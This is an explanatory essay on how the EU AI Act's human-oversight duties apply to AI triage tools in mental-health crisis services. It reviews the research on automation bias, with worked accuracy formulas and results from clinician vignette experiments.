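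Leaving a faulty tool running can be worse than stopping it. If an update has made the tool rate suicidal people as routine, seeing patients in order of arrival is safer. The nurse can weigh this up only if she knows beforehand what will happen when she stops the tool. She may also need a less drastic option, such as turning off the redirections to self-help while the ranking continues. The Act's wording allows for this, since it covers intervening in a system as well as interrupting it.

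AESIA's guide comes closer than the Act to dealing with the message queue. It calls for a mechanism to deactivate the system immediately and a business continuity plan to restore the process the system supports. In a crisis service, that plan would have to specify who sorts the messages by hand and who calls in more staff.

### How much the qualifiers leave open

Oversight measures must be "commensurate" with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use, and the five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The same article can therefore cover very different products. A stop button is essential in a live queue, but it adds little to a tool that sends a clinician one report before an appointment, because the clinician can ignore the report.

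For the crisis tool, the risk of death and the ranking's taking effect without approval both call for strict oversight. The context is less clear-cut, because people in distress and overworked staff are reasons for more checking, but checking every message before it enters the queue would bring back much of the delay that the tool should remove. Article 14 does not settle how much checking is enough, so a provider could use these facts to defend occasional spot checks, while a regulator could use them to demand that someone read every message rated as routine.

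The provider is the first to judge which measures are proportionate, since it designs the system and writes the instructions. An authority or a court may disagree later, perhaps only after someone has been harmed. The qualifiers don't remove the requirement in paragraph 1 that oversight be effective. A provider can argue that a cheaper measure works well enough in its setting, but it would be strange to call a measure proportionate if it did not work.

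### What the service must do

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A psychiatric nurse can recognise an emergency but may know nothing about the tool's weaknesses, so professional qualifications alone don't make her a competent overseer. The service also has to decide whether its counsellors are overseers. If they are briefly trained volunteers, like those at Crisis Text Line, the service might reasonably reserve that role for the nurse. Authority means at least that she can change the order of the queue without asking anyone. "Support" is the vaguest of the four terms. It could include technical help, a second opinion or enough time, but the article sets no staffing level and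 no limit on how many cases a person may oversee.

Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and activities when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. If the instructions tell the nurse to read every routine message within ten minutes, the service may decide whether one nurse or two share the work, but it must follow the instructions and can't skip the reading. A cautious provider has a reason to write demanding oversight into the manual, because doing so protects the provider while the service pays for it. A service should therefore read that part of the manual before it signs a contract.

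The deployer must monitor the system according to its instructions. If it has reason to think that the system may endanger people even when staff use it correctly, it must suspend its use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules. A crisis service could therefore be legally required to turn off its triage tool on a busy night, which is another reason to plan how staff would manage the queue without it.

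A service that uses the tool must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including a person's death or serious harm to their health. If someone dies by suicide after the tool rates their message as routine, the rating may have indirectly contributed to the death by delaying help. But a provider that had stated in advance that the tool misses some emergencies could say that the tool worked as described. The definition doesn't make clear whether such a death counts as a serious incident. A service would be wise to report it anyway, because a pattern of similar misses may be visible only to a provider that hears from many services.

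Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs, as far as they control them, for a period that suits its purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Providers have a matching duty for the logs under their own control, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a page of an online edition of the Act. AESIA recommends that the logs record both what the system proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did. Without the second entry, nobody can later find out how often the nurse changed a rating.

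Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist in decisions about people must tell those people that the system is in use. Article 26 doesn't specify the timing or wording of this notice. For someone in crisis, one plain sentence before the chat begins is probably better than a page of legal text. This second duty applies only to Annex III systems, so it doesn't cover a tool that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

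Some further duties apply only to certain deployers. A service that controls the tool's input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. A public authority must check that the provider has registered the tool in the EU's database of high-risk systems, and must not use it otherwise.

### Instructions, training, assessments and fines

An overseer can know a system's limits only if the provider discloses them. AESIA points out that the first ability in Article 14 therefore overlaps with Article 13, which requires instructions for use that cover the system's capabilities and limitations. Much of what the nurse knows about the crisis tool will come from these instructions or from training based on them.

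A separate duty on "AI literacy" covers the staff of every provider and deployer, whatever the system's level of risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff were sufficiently literate in AI. They now have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened small ones. A short course may now be enough for a counsellor who is not an overseer. The nurse, who is an overseer, comes under the stricter Article 26, which requires the training needed to oversee this system.

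Article 27 also requires certain deployers of Annex III systems, including public bodies, to assess how their use of the system may affect fundamental rights before they start using it. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the information when it changes. The European Commission's AI Office has drafted a questionnaire for this assessment, and *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on it until 15 January 2027. The assessment could help the crisis service if it makes someone write down, before the launch, what staff will do when the tool fails, but it could also become a formality.

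Breaching most of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. People affected by a high-risk system can complain to a market surveillance authority. They can also obtain an explanation of an individual decision that relied on an Annex III system, according to the same summary. A person who waited too long in the queue might have trouble using either right, because they would first have to suspect that the ranking caused the delay.

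### The standard and guidelines that will fill in the details

The most important of the pending documents is a European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. Providers don't have to use it, but those that do will be presumed to comply if the final version becomes a harmonised standard. In December 2025, AESIA's guide referred to a planned standard that combined oversight with logging and transparency, but oversight now has its own part. The German standards body DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, and its record gives 7 October as the deadline for public comments.

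The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the ordinary sense of these terms, the nurse would be doing the first if she went through last night's ratings, the second if she stepped in when an alert told her something seemed wrong, and the third if she watched the queue during her shift. Retrospective review can reveal a pattern of errors, but it comes too late to help the person who waited last night. Alerts help in time only if the right cases trigger them, and low confidence did not identify the emergencies that the chatbots missed.

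Several headings in the draft standard cover problems that Article 14 doesn't address. One is "reaction timeframe", which matters in a crisis service because an override may be useless an hour later. Others cover "overload and conflict" and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft also has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on the transition to a safe state, so the final standard may clarify these terms. The headings alone don't establish how quickly an overseer must be able to react or how much work counts as overload.

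The draft has two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. Article 14 mentions only awareness. Both clauses fit on a single page with the start of the next topic, while the clauses on remote biometric identification run over three pages. The testing clause could still be strict, but its length leaves little room for detail about how to test a triage tool.

AESIA's guide is more concrete and suggests that providers include a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether users notice. In one example, a system proposes an unsuitable dose of insulin, which the doctor has to spot and correct. The crisis service could do the same with invented messages, some of which the tool would rate far too low. AESIA restricts this mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could hurt someone.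 It also recommends that organisations assess what staff have learned in training.

The Spanish guide is less convincing on how closely people should be involved. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many. It does not particularly recommend letting the system act first and having a person correct it afterwards. These recommendations suit the guide's own examples, a doctor approving a dose and an official approving a family's benefits, because both have some time to decide. In a crisis queue, people would have to wait while each action is validated. It might be better to let the tool move people up the queue at once but require a person's approval before it sends anyone away. AESIA planned to revise the guide after the Digital Omnibus.

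The European Commission has said that it will follow its guidelines on classification with guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. The Digital Omnibus also sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines to help companies combine the Act's requirements with those of product law for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. If these guidelines appear at the deadline, companies will have a year before the rules apply to these products, but a provider that wants to sell a triage tool in 2028 will have to design much of it before the guidelines are published.

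For medical devices, the Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Limiting Article 14 this way would be hard to justify, because the MDR has no equivalent. The power doesn't extend to Article 26, so hospitals would keep their duties as deployers. This change is much narrower than the separate proposal to take medical devices out of most of the Act.

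### Awareness of automation bias, but no duty to prevent it

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how the Act handles over-reliance. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. But it only requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and doesn't expressly require anyone to reduce it. The European Parliament had earlier called for safe design and for oversight supported by training in order to "overcome" automation bias. The final Act's preamble does not include that explanation.

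Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notice requirement. The provider of the crisis tool could add an on-screen warning telling staff not to rely too much on the ratings, and do nothing more. The two scholars argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, a provider must check whether its measures actually make overseers aware, and if awareness does not help, providers and deployers must take proportionate steps that do. This reading is plausible, but no court has yet ruled on it.

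Laux and Ruschemeier also object to how the Act divides responsibility. Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, accountability and screen design, among other things. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest and employs the staff who over-rely on the system. But the Act mentions automation bias only in Article 14, which is addressed to providers. In the crisis service, the provider must help the nurse stay aware of the bias, but the manager who gives her twice as many chats to watch has no express duty to consider how this affects her judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier would read the "competence, training and support" in Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers share the duty as far as they control the causes.

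Even on that reading, the duty would be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely proves that a person was biased. The nurse may have accepted a wrong rating because she trusted the tool too much, or because she read the message carefully and made the same mistake as the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine the conditions of the oversight, for instance by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. If the logs showed that the nurse had confirmed 40 ratings in one minute, an expert could cite that as evidence that she wasn't paying attention. There is also often no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of fairness in hiring, and the same problem arises in psychiatric triage, where clinicians often disagree about how urgent a case is.

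There is a good case for the Act's loose wording, and Laux and Ruschemeier make much of it themselves. The Act covers recruitment and policing as well as healthcare, and a measure that works in one setting may be useless in another. Research on how people work with AI is still developing, so a detailed rule from 2024 might already require the wrong thing. Stronger warnings could also make overseers reject good advice. A nurse who distrusted the tool might push back patients it had correctly moved forward, and they would wait longer as a result. Because the Act mentions automation bias but not the opposite error, under-reliance, it even gives providers a reason to encourage such distrust.

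These are strong reasons not to write one method into law, but weaker reasons to leave open whether anyone must check that the chosen method works. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people interact with AI, so that the required measures can change with the evidence. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. The testing clause in the later draft standard suggests that the standards body is at least considering it. The cost of a test before launch seems easy to justify for a tool that determines how long suicidal people wait.

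## What automation bias is and how to measure it

The AI Act's definition of automation bias covers both relying on a system's output automatically and relying on it too much. A person can do one without the other. A nurse who accepts every rating from an excellent triage tool without reading the messages relies on it automatically, but perhaps no more than its record justifies. Laux and Ruschemeier find the definition legally convenient but scientifically simplified. In a test of an oversight arrangement, the clearest sign of automation bias is a mistake that someone makes with the system's advice and would not have made without it.

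### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on the subject began in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the work of flying. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three ways the use of automation goes wrong. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. "Disuse" is the neglect of a system, commonly after too many false alarms. "Abuse" is the automation of a task by designers and managers without due regard for the people who have to work with it, so that the human job becomes a by-product of the automation. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues noted in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), written for the US Army, that research had found both over-use and under-use to be common. Both could happen in triage. The chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested exaggerated urgency far more often than they missed it, and staff using such a tool might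 well stop taking its high ratings seriously.

In the same decade, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her collaborator Kathleen Mosier began to call over-reliance on automated advice "automation bias". *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Over 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, missed six events and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

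Students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events with the aid, compared with 0.18 without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map showed that each was wrong. On average, they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

Medicine took up the idea later. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) brought together research on automation bias and complacency, which others had typically considered separately. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) systematically reviewed the research, focusing on healthcare. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), reports that 74 of 13,821 papers met the review's criteria, most of them from aviation or healthcare. The healthcare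 studies mainly concerned software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, followed by programs that interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity.

### Commission and omission

A commission error means acting on a system's wrong advice, and an omission error means failing to act because the system raised no alarm. The students in Skitka's study made both. In mental health, a clinician makes a commission error by booking a suicidal patient for next week because the software recommends it. A team makes an omission error if it doesn't call a patient who is missing from the monthly high-risk list but whose danger it would have noticed without the list.

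Many triage tools blur the distinction between omission and commission errors because they rate every patient. A rating of "routine" is advice, but it is also the absence of an alarm. Goddard counts inaction after a falsely reassuring output as an omission error. A researcher who shows clinicians a written recommendation of routine care could reasonably count the same mistake as a commission error. It is often more useful to know whether the clinician looked at the case at all, because only someone who read the patient's message had a chance to correct the rating.

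Researchers disagree about which error is more common. Goddard cites two studies by Skitka and colleagues with more commission than omission errors, and an aviation study by Mosier and colleagues with a 55% omission rate and no commission errors. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. If that holds in triage, staff will find it hardest to catch ratings that are too low, which are also the most dangerous errors.

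### Related biases, and justified trust

Complacency is a failure to monitor. Parasuraman and Manzey found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are also less likely to catch a system's errors if it has generally been reliable or if they are at the end of a shift. A nurse who stops looking at "routine" messages after three quiet weeks has become complacent. But if she reads a message about a planned overdose and leaves it at "routine" because the tool labelled it that way, a failure to monitor can't explain her mistake. Goddard therefore treats such commission errors as clearer evidence of automation bias.

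Anchoring is the tendency to keep estimates close to the first figure seen, whoever supplied it. A clinician who would have put a patient's risk at 30% might say 20% after seeing a risk score of 10%. She might do the same if a colleague had written the 10% in the notes. To separate anchoring from automation bias, an experimenter could show two groups the same figure, telling one group that it came from software and the other that it came from a colleague. If both groups' estimates move equally far towards the figure, its source made no difference.

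Confirmation bias means giving too much weight to evidence for what one already believes and ignoring evidence against it. A clinician who thinks a frequent caller exaggerates will welcome a low rating from the software and dismiss a high one. If the low rating is wrong, accepting it would look like automation bias, although she would have made the same mistake without the software.

Another reason one bad decision rarely proves bias is that the clinician may have been right to trust the tool. If a tool is right 98 times in 100 and nothing about the patient suggests an error, following it is reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. It takes many cases to show whether the clinician also follows the tool when there are signs that it is wrong.

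### Why people rely too much

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that checking takes effort. In an early definition quoted by Goddard, people with automation bias use the output as a mental shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. If they do this to save effort, they should over-rely most where checking is hardest. In their systematic review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found some support for this. Automation bias appeared even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis, if the advice was complicated to verify. Checking a suicide-risk rating may take an interview and a call to the family, whereas Skitka's students could check the aid by looking at a gauge.

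People may also treat the machine as an authority. Goddard describes a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants tended to trust an automated aid over a human one, and she notes that people trust a system more if they believe it is expert. In three of the experiments she reviewed, confidence in one's own judgement reduced reliance on outside help. Chatbots might seem more authoritative because they write fluently and sound confident. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly. Authority can't be the whole explanation, since Skitka's students followed an aid they underrated.

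A third explanation is that people try less hard when they share responsibility for a task, which psychologists call social loafing. The more Skitka's students felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map, the more errors they made, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But the students answered these questions after the session, so some may have stopped checking first and justified it later. In a follow-up with 144 students, pairs did not miss significantly fewer unannounced events than students who worked alone. Social loafing could explain this too, since people can presumably also loaf when they share a task with a colleague.

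Time pressure probably makes over-reliance worse, because checking is the easiest step to skip, but the evidence is limited. Goddard planned to test time pressure on family doctors but dropped that part of her experiment because too few took part. One study in her review found that people performed better on harder trials, perhaps because the difficulty made them inspect the data more closely. A clinician with plenty of time might also inspect a difficult case more closely, but one with 40 cases to clear in a morning has little opportunity to do so.

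### Measuring the clinician and the tool together

To measure reliance, a researcher divides the cases by whether the advice was right. If *a* is the share of cases in which it was right, then:

final accuracy = a × P(right | advice right) + (1 − a) × P(right | advice wrong)

P(right | advice right) is the share of cases with right advice in which the final decision is also right. If it is below 100%, the clinician has rejected some good advice. P(right | advice wrong) is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the final decision is still right. It measures how often the clinician corrects the tool, which is the main reason to have an overseer.

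Take an invented tool that advises on 2,000 patients and is right about 85% of them. A clinician working alone would be right about 75%. With the tool, she makes the right decision in 97% of cases after right advice and in 30% after wrong advice:

0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.8695

Together, the clinician and the tool are right about 87% of the time, which is better than either alone, but she fails to correct 70% of the tool's errors. The tool gives wrong advice for 300 of the 2,000 patients. She makes the right decision for 90 of them and a wrong one for the other 210. (If there are more than two possible answers, a few of the 210 may be her own mistakes rather than the tool's.) She also rejects right advice for 51 of the other 1,700 patients, so the total number of errors falls from 300 to 261.

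Very different kinds of oversight can produce the same 87%. All three services in the table are invented, and Service A is the example above.

| | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the tool | 85% | 85% | 87% |
| Right after right advice | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| Right after wrong advice | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Final accuracy | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Wrong decisions after wrong advice, per 2,000 patients | 210 | 90 | 260 |
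| Wrong decisions after right advice, per 2,000 patients | 51 | 170 | 0 |

A manager who saw only the final accuracy could not distinguish service C, where nobody corrects the tool, from service B, where clinicians correct most of the tool's mistakes. Final accuracy can also rise while oversight gets worse. Suppose an update makes service A's tool 92% accurate, and its clinicians relax, accepting 99% of the right advice and correcting only 10% of the wrong advice. Final accuracy rises from 87% to 92%, although the clinicians catch a much smaller share of the tool's errors than before.

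The table also doesn't show whether A or B is safer. Clinicians in service B replace a right rating with a wrong one 170 times. These changes waste appointments if most of them bring patients forward unnecessarily, but if most send people in danger to the back of the queue, service B may be less safe. A study of triage should therefore apply the formula separately to emergencies and to less urgent cases.

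Skitka's results show a similar pattern in real people. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 83.03 of the 88 events for which it was right and 5.64 of the 12 for which it was wrong or silent, a total of 88.67. Students without the aid averaged 83.68 in total, so the aid helped overall. But on the 12 events where the aid failed, the unaided students got nearly all right and the aided students fewer than half.

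### Why a study needs a baseline without advice

Clinicians also make mistakes on their own, so a study without a comparison group will overstate how many errors the software causes. Goddard pooled four healthcare studies, three on reading ECGs and one on nurses checking drug orders. After wrong computer output, 231 of 427 decisions (54%) were wrong, compared with 172 of 407 (42%) in the comparison groups, which did not see that output. The pooled estimate was that wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

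The clinician's accuracy without the tool has to be measured on the same cases as her accuracy with it. In the example, she is right about 75% of all patients when she works alone. If she would also be right about 75% of the 300 patients the tool gets wrong, the wrong advice lowered her accuracy on them from 75% to 30%. But a tool's mistakes may fall on patients who are difficult for everyone. If she would be right about only 35% of these 300 patients by herself, the wrong advice lowered her accuracy by five percentage points, and she would have made most of her errors anyway because the cases are hard. This is a realistic concern in psychiatric triage, since all the emergencies the chatbots missed came from nine of the 28 emergency cases.

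Some studies have no baseline. Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered a trial in which 50 doctors were to judge six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group would get deliberate errors in three of the cases and the other would get none, but no group would work without recommendations. With the numbers from the example, this design would find a gap of 67 points, between 97% and 30%. If the doctors would have scored 75% alone, only 45 of those points are harm from being misled. The other 22 are what correct advice would have added to their score. The design can show that errors in the advice matter, but not how much worse the doctors did than they would have done alone. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

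To get a baseline, researchers commonly either have a separate group work without advice, as Skitka did, or ask each clinician for a decision before showing the advice and then allow changes. Goddard considers switches from a right answer to a wrong one the clearest measure of automation bias, because it excludes answers that were wrong from the start. But asking first may make clinicians think harder about the case than usual or want to defend their answer, so they might follow the rating more often in a service that shows it before they see the patient.

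The formula also requires the tool's accuracy, *a*, and Goddard found that very few of the healthcare studies stated it. Experimenters often set it themselves and include many wrong answers so that they have enough to analyse. Final accuracy in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to final accuracy in a service whose tool is wrong once in 20 cases. Keeping the two conditional figures and replacing *a* with the accuracy of the service's tool may give too optimistic an estimate. Several of the studies Goddard reviewed found more complacency with highly reliable systems, so clinicians who rarely see an error may miss a larger share of the errors that do occur.

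### If the tool is more accurate than the clinician

Suppose the same tool and clinician have to decide only whether a patient must be seen today. The tool is right 85% of the time, the clinician 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 650 of 2,000 patients, and the tool will be right about 425 of these. The clinician should therefore defer to the tool unless she has a specific reason to doubt it about a particular patient. If she always defers, her accuracy will rise from 75% to 85%. It seems odd to call this a bias when, if anything, the bias would be to insist on her own view. Laux and Ruschemeier mention research on "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm has proved more accurate.

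This argument is right that a clinician who can't tell the tool's good advice from its bad advice does better for her patients by following it. But if she always defers, P(right | advice right) is 100%, P(right | advice wrong) is zero, and the final accuracy is *a*. Her review delays each decision without changing it, so a hospital that counts on her to catch the tool's mistakes has no protection against them. She also fits the first half of the AI Act's definition of automation bias, because she relies on the output automatically, even though she doesn't over-rely on it.

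Whether her deference is a mistake depends on what else she knows or could easily find out. Skitka's students made an error when they followed the aid against their gauges, because they knew the gauges were never wrong. Their reliance looks reasonable only when judged by their average score, which was slightly better than the 88 they would have got by always following the aid. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines commission errors in this narrower way, as following incorrect AI advice despite having contradictory clinical information. A crisis clinician seldom has anything as dependable as those gauges, but she may have information that nobody entered into the tool, such as a mother's report that the patient has given away his dog.

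A clinician can therefore improve on a tool that is more accurate than she is, as the one in the first example did. She needs to correct more of its wrong advice than she spoils of its right advice:

(1 − a) × P(right | advice wrong) > a × P(wrong | advice right)

In that example, the left side is 4.5% of all patients and the right side about 2.6%. The condition becomes much harder to meet as tools improve. If a tool is 97% accurate and the clinician wrongly rejects 3% of its right advice, she must correct 97% of its wrong advice to break even. Telling her to disagree more often could then easily lower average accuracy. That instruction could still be worthwhile in triage, because the inequality weights all errors equally, whereas correcting one under-triage of a suicidal patient may justify several unnecessary urgent appointments.

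Deferring to the tool also makes sense only if it is more accurate than the clinician for the patients she sees. A tool that performed well among adults in one city may do worse with teenagers or with people writing in a second language, and an update can change its accuracy for everyone. A clinician who always defers is unlikely to notice, and because her decisions always match the tool's, nobody else could discover the problem by comparing the two in the logs.

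## How often clinicians follow wrong AI advice

In experiments, most clinicians accept some wrong advice from software and reject some right advice, but the balance differs greatly between experiments. In one, clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations. In another, they paid so little attention to the software that even its right recommendations barely improved their decisions. Only a few of these experiments involve mental-health cases, and only one of those concerns triage, so some of the most useful figures come from other parts of medicine. Nearly all the experiments are vignette studies, in which clinicians judge written or filmed cases instead of real patients.

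### Wrong advice about antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed experiment in mental health. The researchers asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them in psychiatry, to choose an antidepressant for patients with major depression. Each clinician judged 17 scenarios. Five came without advice, as a baseline. The other twelve came with a recommendation that appeared to come from a machine-learning model, although the researchers had chosen it themselves. Eight recommendations were right and four were wrong.

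Five experts in psychiatric medication had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as the best choice (1 point), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst choice (0). The right recommendations scored 1 and the wrong ones 0. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.299 with a wrong recommendation and 0.384 with a right one. The drop after wrong advice was statistically significant, but the gain after right advice was not. Over all twelve scenarios with advice, clinicians averaged 0.356, almost the same as without advice. A clinician who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667.

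Wrong advice lowered the clinicians' scores somewhat, but they lost far more points by not following correct advice. If they had always followed the correct recommendations, they would have scored 1 on those scenarios instead of 0.384. The answer key may explain some of this gap, since prescribers can reasonably disagree about antidepressants and all five experts worked in the north-eastern United States. The researchers also presented each recommendation as the work of a different model, so the clinicians could not learn that the advice was usually good.

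The design may also have made wrong advice easier to resist than it would be in triage. The screen listed other options that the experts considered reasonable, even when the top recommendation was wrong, so a clinician who doubted the first drug could pick another. A triage tool that rates a message as "routine" usually offers no alternative.

Jacobs and colleagues also tested whether explanations help. Some recommendations came with none. Others came with a placebo, a sentence stating only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. A third version listed four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction, and a fourth gave experts' rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone who can't sleep. With wrong recommendations, the clinicians' average scores were:

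| Explanation | Average score after wrong advice |
|---|---|
| None | 0.298 |
| Placebo sentence | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Experts' rules of thumb | 0.327 |
| *Baseline without any advice* | *0.357* |

None of the explanations brought the score back to the baseline. The list of features had the lowest score, and the only one significantly below the baseline. That doesn't prove it is worse than no explanation, because each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation of each kind and the differences between the versions were small. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that the list was convincing because it was simple. The rules of thumb at least included reasons not to prescribe a drug, so an attentive reader could check the recommendation against them.

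*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites similar evidence from outside psychiatry. In a randomised vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. This casts doubt on adding an explanation to every output as a way to satisfy Article 14. An explanation of a wrong rating is still an argument for that rating. The chatbots in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, for example, gave justifications for ratings that missed emergencies.

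The clinicians felt about as sure of the worse decisions they made with wrong advice as of their better ones. On a five-point scale, their confidence averaged 3.67 without advice, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. They rated the wrong recommendations slightly less helpful than the right ones (3.40 against 3.52), so they seem to have sensed a problem, but not strongly enough to avoid the worse decisions.

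### Psychiatrists who discount advice from AI

Clinicians may ignore good advice because it comes from a machine. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej et al., 2023) tested this with 83 psychiatrists and trainees, most of whom had less than six years' experience. They reviewed a series of visits by a patient with depression, each with a summary of the clinical notes and a treatment recommendation. Some of the summaries and recommendations were deliberately wrong. Everyone saw the same content, but the researchers told some participants that an AI had produced it and others that the patient's own psychiatrist had.

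On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated correct recommendations 3.61 on average when they thought a psychiatrist had made them and 3.13 when they thought an AI had. Incorrect recommendations scored 1.86 and 1.75 respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI label seemed to make good advice less attractive to participants without making them noticeably more alert to bad advice. This contrast is only suggestive, because the test of whether the label's effect depended on the quality of the advice narrowly missed statistical significance.

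Participants were much better at spotting wrong recommendations than wrong summaries. The difference between right and wrong recommendations was nearly 1.6 points, compared with 0.65 for summaries. A psychiatrist can check a recommendation against the treatment guidelines she knows, but a wrong summary may look fine until she reads the notes behind it. This matters for intake tools because many services use them mainly for their summaries.

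Maslej and colleagues measured opinions of advice, and clinicians can think poorly of bad advice and still make a bad decision after seeing it. The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment also found the wrong recommendations less useful, but they still chose worse drugs after seeing them. Maslej and colleagues also compared the AI with the patient's treating psychiatrist, who would know things about the patient that software would not, so some of the preference for the human may have been sensible.

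Family doctors, who are often the first to see people with mental-health problems, seem to trust AI more for some decisions than for others. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 420 US physicians in family and internal medicine about a fictional patient, Jess, and a fictional AI tool, MedAssist. They randomly assigned each physician to decide either whether to prescribe an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, or whether to refer Jess for a formal assessment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Those deciding on the prescription trusted the tool less and said they relied more on their own examination. The differences were small, about 0.2 points on five-point scales, and came from exploratory analyses.

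The researchers also varied how much the physicians learned about the tool. More information changed neither their confidence in their decisions nor their view of whether the tool improved care. This is discouraging for the AI Act's reliance on instructions for use, although real instructions would include more about a tool's weaknesses than a short survey can. The survey has no right answer for Jess, so it can't show whether anyone's trust was misplaced. Its participants may also be unusual. The researchers had drawn a sample of 10,000 physicians to find 420. The first three months of emails produced 35 complete responses, according to their protocol, Kim, Yang and colleagues' *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (2024).

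### Advice that agrees with the clinician

The one experiment on mental-health triage points to a third pattern, in which clinicians favour AI advice that agrees with them rather than following or dismissing it across the board. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental-health professionals and psychology students written cases with assessments and triage advice from a mock AI system. The participants trusted and accepted the advice more when it matched their initial diagnosis and their intuition. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that differed from their own judgement. Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias and conclude that practitioners could correct faulty recommendations.

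Some of this behaviour is rational. In the earlier example, where a tool and a clinician each decide whether a patient must be seen today, they are right in 94% of the cases where they agree, but the tool is right in only 65% of the cases where they disagree. The clinician should therefore trust advice more when it matches her own judgement, but she shouldn't dismiss it when it doesn't.

This habit protects a clinician well against wrong advice on cases she would have judged correctly by herself, but it gives her no protection when she and the tool make the same mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), an experiment with 28 pathology experts, uses the term "false confirmation" for inaccurate AI output that reinforces a person's error. This could happen often in triage, because the same information, such as a patient's statement that he has no plans to harm himself, may lead both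 clinicians and software to rate the risk too low.

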